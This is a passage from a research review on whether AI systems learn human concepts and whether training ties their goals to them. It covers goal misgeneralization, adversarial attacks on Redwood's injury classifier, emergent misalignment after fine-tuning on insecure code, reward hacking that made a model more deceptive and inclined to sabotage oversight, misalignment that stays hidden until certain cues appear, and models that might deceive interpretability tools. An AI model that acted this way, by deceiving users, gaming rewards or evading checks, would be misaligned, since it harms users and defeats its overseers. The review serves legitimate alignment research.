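Wentworth and Lorell think experience already shows a high degree of convergence. They cite, among other evidence, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that neural networks represent the world more similarly as they improve. Huh and colleagues tested whether two networks place the same items close together, so they could compare a vision network given photographs with a language model given only the captions. More capable language models matched the vision networks better, but the score reached only about 0.16 out of 1. The test mostly covered things that can be photographed, and people had chosen the pictures and written the captions, which may account for some of the match.

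Even networks built in the same way can differ. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on a task from abstract algebra that involves neither human data nor physical objects. All the networks learned solutions from the same family, but which ones each network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. Image classifiers have also relied on texture where people rely on shape. Wentworth attributed this to their convolutional design, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture and so favours repeating patterns. That explanation is reasonable, but it implies that a network's design can affect its concepts, as the world can.

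Du and colleagues compared models with people more directly in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025). They repeatedly gave models three objects and asked which was the odd one out, collecting 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects. They used the answers to derive 66 dimensions on which the objects varied, many of them easy to interpret. The objects also formed groups similar to those in human judgements. Shani and colleagues likewise found in *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) that language models form broad categories much like people's. But the models were poor at finer distinctions, such as how typical an item is of its category (people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin).

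Both studies are about everyday things, not values, and the models had learned from enormous amounts of human writing. The models may group objects as people do because people's descriptions already group them that way. This hardly matters for Shah's argument, since he expected AI to learn human concepts from internet text and needs it to have them whatever their source. It matters more for Wentworth's claim that the world itself would lead very different minds to the same concepts.

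AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is a better test of that claim because it learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) used simple statistical models to look for human chess concepts in its network and found many, including some related to king safety. Human training data can't explain this match, although people did invent the rules of chess.

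AlphaZero also had concepts that human players lacked. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that were absent from human games and that another network could learn from examples. They then gave four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new positions. All four improved. Four players is a small sample, but the result fits Shah's 2019 guess that AI would learn features like ours first and later move beyond them. It also suggests that people can learn at least some of the new concepts.

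The evidence about values, as opposed to chess concepts, comes almost entirely from language models. One argument in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* is that current systems have to understand what people mean by "helpfulness" and "honesty" very early in their development. GPT-4's sensible answers to ethical questions are consistent with that. But these systems learned about honesty from people's own accounts of it, so their success can't show that an AI trained on little human text would form the same concept. If future systems learn more from their own experience, as AlphaZero did, their concepts of people may depend more on what helps them predict and influence people, and less on how people describe themselves.

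## Whether training attaches an AI's goals to the concepts it has learned

Shah thought that if an AI already has the concept its makers care about, a modest amount of feedback might be enough to attach its goals to that concept. To test this, researchers need an intended concept and a lookalike that call for the same behavior throughout training but different behavior in a new situation. It supports Shah's view if the system follows the intended concept in the new situation, and Yudkowsky's if it competently follows the lookalike. A system that breaks down, or that never had the intended concept, is poor evidence for either view.

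### Goal misgeneralization

In October 2022, Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind published *Goal Misgeneralization*, which describes cases like the five or so that Shah had mentioned to Yudkowsky. They defined goal misgeneralization as what happens when a system gets correct feedback in training but then, in a new situation, competently pursues a goal its makers did not intend. The system must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little extra tuning would get it to do the task well. Their definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

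Their main example is an agent in a simulated 3D world with obstacles and coloured spheres. The agent must visit the spheres in an order that changes at random between episodes. It gets a positive reward for reaching the correct next sphere and a negative one for reaching a wrong sphere, and it can see the rewards it has received. During training, a second bot sometimes visits the spheres in the right order and may vanish partway through. The agent learned to follow this bot and to remember the route once the bot had gone, so it usually got the order right at the first attempt.

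The researchers then replaced the expert bot with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed it, collecting repeated penalties, and did far worse than if it had moved at random. The rewards had been correct throughout, and none were for following the bot. The agent could still get around the obstacles. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. They counted that as an ordinary failure because the agent was no longer doing anything competently.

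This is the pattern Yudkowsky expected, on a small scale. "Follow the bot" and "visit the spheres in the right order" called for the same behavior in training, and the agent's skill carried over to the new situation but the intended goal did not. However, the agent learned by trial and error in one simulated world, so there is little reason to think it already had a concept of the correct order. It was also trained separately to predict where the bot was, which may have made following the bot easier to learn.

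Another of their examples comes closer to Shah's proposal because it used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They prompted it with ten sample dialogues about expressions such as x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknowns. Gopher was supposed to ask the user for each unknown value and then work out the answer. It did well with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, even though the prompt also told it to give the answer once it knew all the values. The ten examples had apparently taught it to ask at least one question first. However, the examples were in the prompt, so they did not change the network itself. Gopher was also of roughly GPT-3's generation, which Shah had thought too weak.

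None of the experiments shows that a system had the intended concept and ignored it, but Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of this. An AI assistant learns to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always meets her friends in restaurants. It might learn to book restaurants instead of arranging meetings wherever she prefers. When the pandemic comes, it knows she would rather have a video call, but it still books a table and tells her vaccinated people can't catch the virus.

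More varied training can remove some of these faults. In one simple game, an agent learned to collect shields while monsters chased it, and kept collecting them after it had destroyed the monsters, when it should have collected apples. Longer training episodes, which included stretches without monsters, fixed this. But developers have to guess in advance which features of the training will later change. Shah and colleagues also warned that they had designed many of their examples to go wrong, so the examples are weak evidence of how often such faults occur in practice. They had not designed the agent with the spheres to fail, however.

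### Redwood's injury classifier

In his debate with Shah, Yudkowsky said that a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, might with luck show what a network learns from human labels. Redwood was trying to teach a model to recognize violence in stories. If Redwood succeeded and then varied the stories enough, Yudkowsky said, people might see what was "actually inside the predicate" the model had learned, in place of nonviolence.

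In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to reject any sentence in which a character got hurt, when another model was writing the next sentence of a story. The classifier first learned from about 166,000 labelled passages of fan fiction. Contractors then tried to write injuries that it would let through, and the researchers added these to its training. By the end, contractors using a special editing tool needed 26 minutes on average to fool it, compared with 13 at the start. On ordinary stories, the original and final versions each missed only 2 of 2,447 injuries.

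In September 2022, Redwood Research admitted that it had fallen "well short" of its aim of building a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. In about 40 minutes, a researcher had found a passage in which a man's eyes explode, he dies instantly, and he then shouts something irrelevant about patrol vehicles. The classifier gave the passage a 0.1% chance of containing an injury. Redwood also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize the style of the contractors' examples, which would have made it look more robust than it was.

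Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* distinguishes two explanations for such failures. The system may have learned the wrong category, or it may understand the world too poorly to apply the right one. In one passage, a character has to press a button before a timer runs out, or a crate will crush her legs. The timer runs out in the next sentence, but the classifier did not infer that the crate had crushed her legs.

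Redwood described mistakes like this as failures of capability that even a model "trying its best" might make. The classifier had 304 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Yudkowsky was right that the network would learn something other than nonviolence, but the experiment provides little evidence about Shah's claim, which concerns systems that do have the concept. Redwood concluded that future projects should study disasters that only a competent system can cause. For example, a system that understands how to hack its own data centre should easily avoid doing so if it has the right incentives. Redwood called this one of its core reasons for optimism about alignment.

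### Emergent misalignment

Later experiments used much more capable models. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. Afterwards, the model behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

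Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and also obtained it with bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct answers to the same kinds of question did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the effect was not simply a loss of that training either.

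How often the models misbehave depends on the model, the data and the test. Wang and colleagues cite one team that got misaligned answers 40% of the time from a model with 14 billion parameters, while 99% of its answers were coherent. But *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that affected models can still refuse openly harmful requests. This distinguishes them from "jailbroken" models, which someone has tricked into ignoring their safety training.

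To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into many separate features. They trained it on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data and got 2.1 million features, then picked out the thousand that had become most active after fine-tuning. They added each of these to the original model's activity to see whether it could cause misalignment, and subtracted it from a misaligned model's activity to see whether that made the model aligned again.

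The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the comparison. Several other strong features related to sarcasm. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. By strengthening one of these features, they could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched for web pages related to the features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

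Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many kinds of character in pretraining, including bad ones. Gradient descent can make bad advice more likely by strengthening a character who would give it, which also strengthens that character's other habits. They also got emergent misalignment when they gave the model only a score for each answer, which carries much less information than a complete example of a bad answer. They concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because a representation of it is already in the model. This is close to Shah's argument that pointing at a known concept should not take many more bits, although nobody would want an AI to pursue this particular concept.

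The result therefore supports both Shah and Yudkowsky. Brief training on a narrow task engaged a broad concept that people can recognize and that the model had apparently learned in pretraining. Shah thought gradient descent might make this kind of connection. But a developer who chose those examples to teach a coding habit would also have got a model that acted like a villain. This fits Yudkowsky's worry that training attaches a system to something other than what its makers meant, which can happen even when the concept is a familiar one.

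This case differs, however, from the coloured spheres, where correct feedback led to the wrong goal. The examples here did show an assistant harming its users, so a harmful character was a reasonable thing to infer from them. Shah's argument requires good examples to engage a good concept just as easily. Wang and colleagues found some evidence of this when they trained the misaligned GPT-4o on correct code. After 35 training steps with four examples each, it gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. Training it on correct health advice instead brought the figure down to 0.5%. But GPT-4o had already been trained at length as a helpful assistant, so these few examples may only have restored what the earlier training had built. The model trained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on correct code.

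*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that researchers should explain the effect by how models generalize from their training data, rather than in terms of characters, and stop treating language models as if they were people. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the leading theory of such characters does not predict how coherent they will be, or whether they fully account for a model's behavior.

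The misalignment also varies from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere, and found no strong example. These results suggest that fine-tuning builds on what is already in the network, but do not show that this is a single concept of a villain.

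### Telling the model that bad behaviour is allowed

One of Betley and colleagues' controls also trained a model on insecure code, but in this data the users asked for it for educational purposes. The resulting model did not show broad misalignment on the standard questions. The training answers still contained security flaws, so the difference was in what they implied about the assistant. A teacher might reasonably give flawed code to a student who asks for it.

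Anthropic has used the same idea against reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in the scoring to get a high score without doing the task properly. Wang and colleagues found that training a model to cheat on real coding problems also made it more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, although it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. Its toxic persona feature also became more active.

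In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the company's production training. They used inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the hack is allowed. A model that uses the hack with permission can still be a helpful assistant, so the training is less likely to make it dishonest. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues confirmed experimentally that such prompts can remove broad misalignment on standard tests.

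They also found that the misalignment can come back. The inoculation prompt itself could trigger misaligned answers, and so could harmless prompts with a similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning. This counts against the idea that the model had simply understood when cheating was allowed, because a prompt that said the opposite should then have made it behave better. The old educational control had the same weakness. When GPT-4.1, a newer model, was trained on those examples, it gave misaligned answers to test questions that included cues from the training, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes.

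The problem was smaller but still present when the model learned from answers it had written itself or when the examples included reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues thought these conditions were closer to Anthropic's production training. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found that a model could remain misaligned in some contexts after further training on human feedback.

Mixing bad examples with good ones can hide misalignment too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. It gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip so that it mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned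 answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when it also had to format its answers as Python strings.

These findings make the quick recovery that Wang and colleagues reported less reassuring. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation. Even after 10,000 examples, the models gave misaligned answers to prompts with cues related to code. A developer who tested them only with standard questions could have concluded that training had attached the models' goals to the right concept, when they had learned to behave well except when prompts contained those cues.

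### Redirecting a system's search

John Wentworth shares Yudkowsky's doubt that ordinary training can reliably point an AI at a chosen goal. When a commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* asked what he hoped would work instead, Wentworth gave "Retargeting The Search" as an example. Researchers would look inside the network to find both the process that searches for good plans and the concept they want it to serve. They would then aim the search directly at that concept instead of relying on gradient descent to connect the two.

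This would avoid the problem of lookalikes that agree in training if researchers could tell the intended concept from its lookalikes inside the network. The network must also contain a search process that they can find and separate from the rest of it. Another commenter, who liked the general approach, warned that an AI's goals might not be explicit objects in a single pass through its network. If advanced AI turns out to be the mishmash of heuristics that Shah described in 2019, there may be no single search to redirect. Wentworth was not committed to the method. He expected the systems that eventually take off to be about one major advance beyond today's designs, and thought no one yet knew what they would look like.

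Wang and colleagues' work on persona features shows that part of this is already possible. They found a concept inside GPT-4o and used it to make the model behave better or worse without further training. But they changed how strongly a type of character influenced the model's answers, which is very different from choosing what a planner tries to achieve. They had to limit the strength of the change to keep incoherent answers to 10% or less. They also knew what misbehaviour to look for and had 44 prompts that could bring it out. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a feature represents what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

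In 2022, Shah and colleagues proposed a more modest use for such tools, in which developers would examine a model's internal computation as well as its outputs and choose models that behave well for good reasons. This might work best against deception, because a deceptive model has to represent the fact that its makers would object to what it is doing. They added that this process might instead produce a model that can also deceive the tools.
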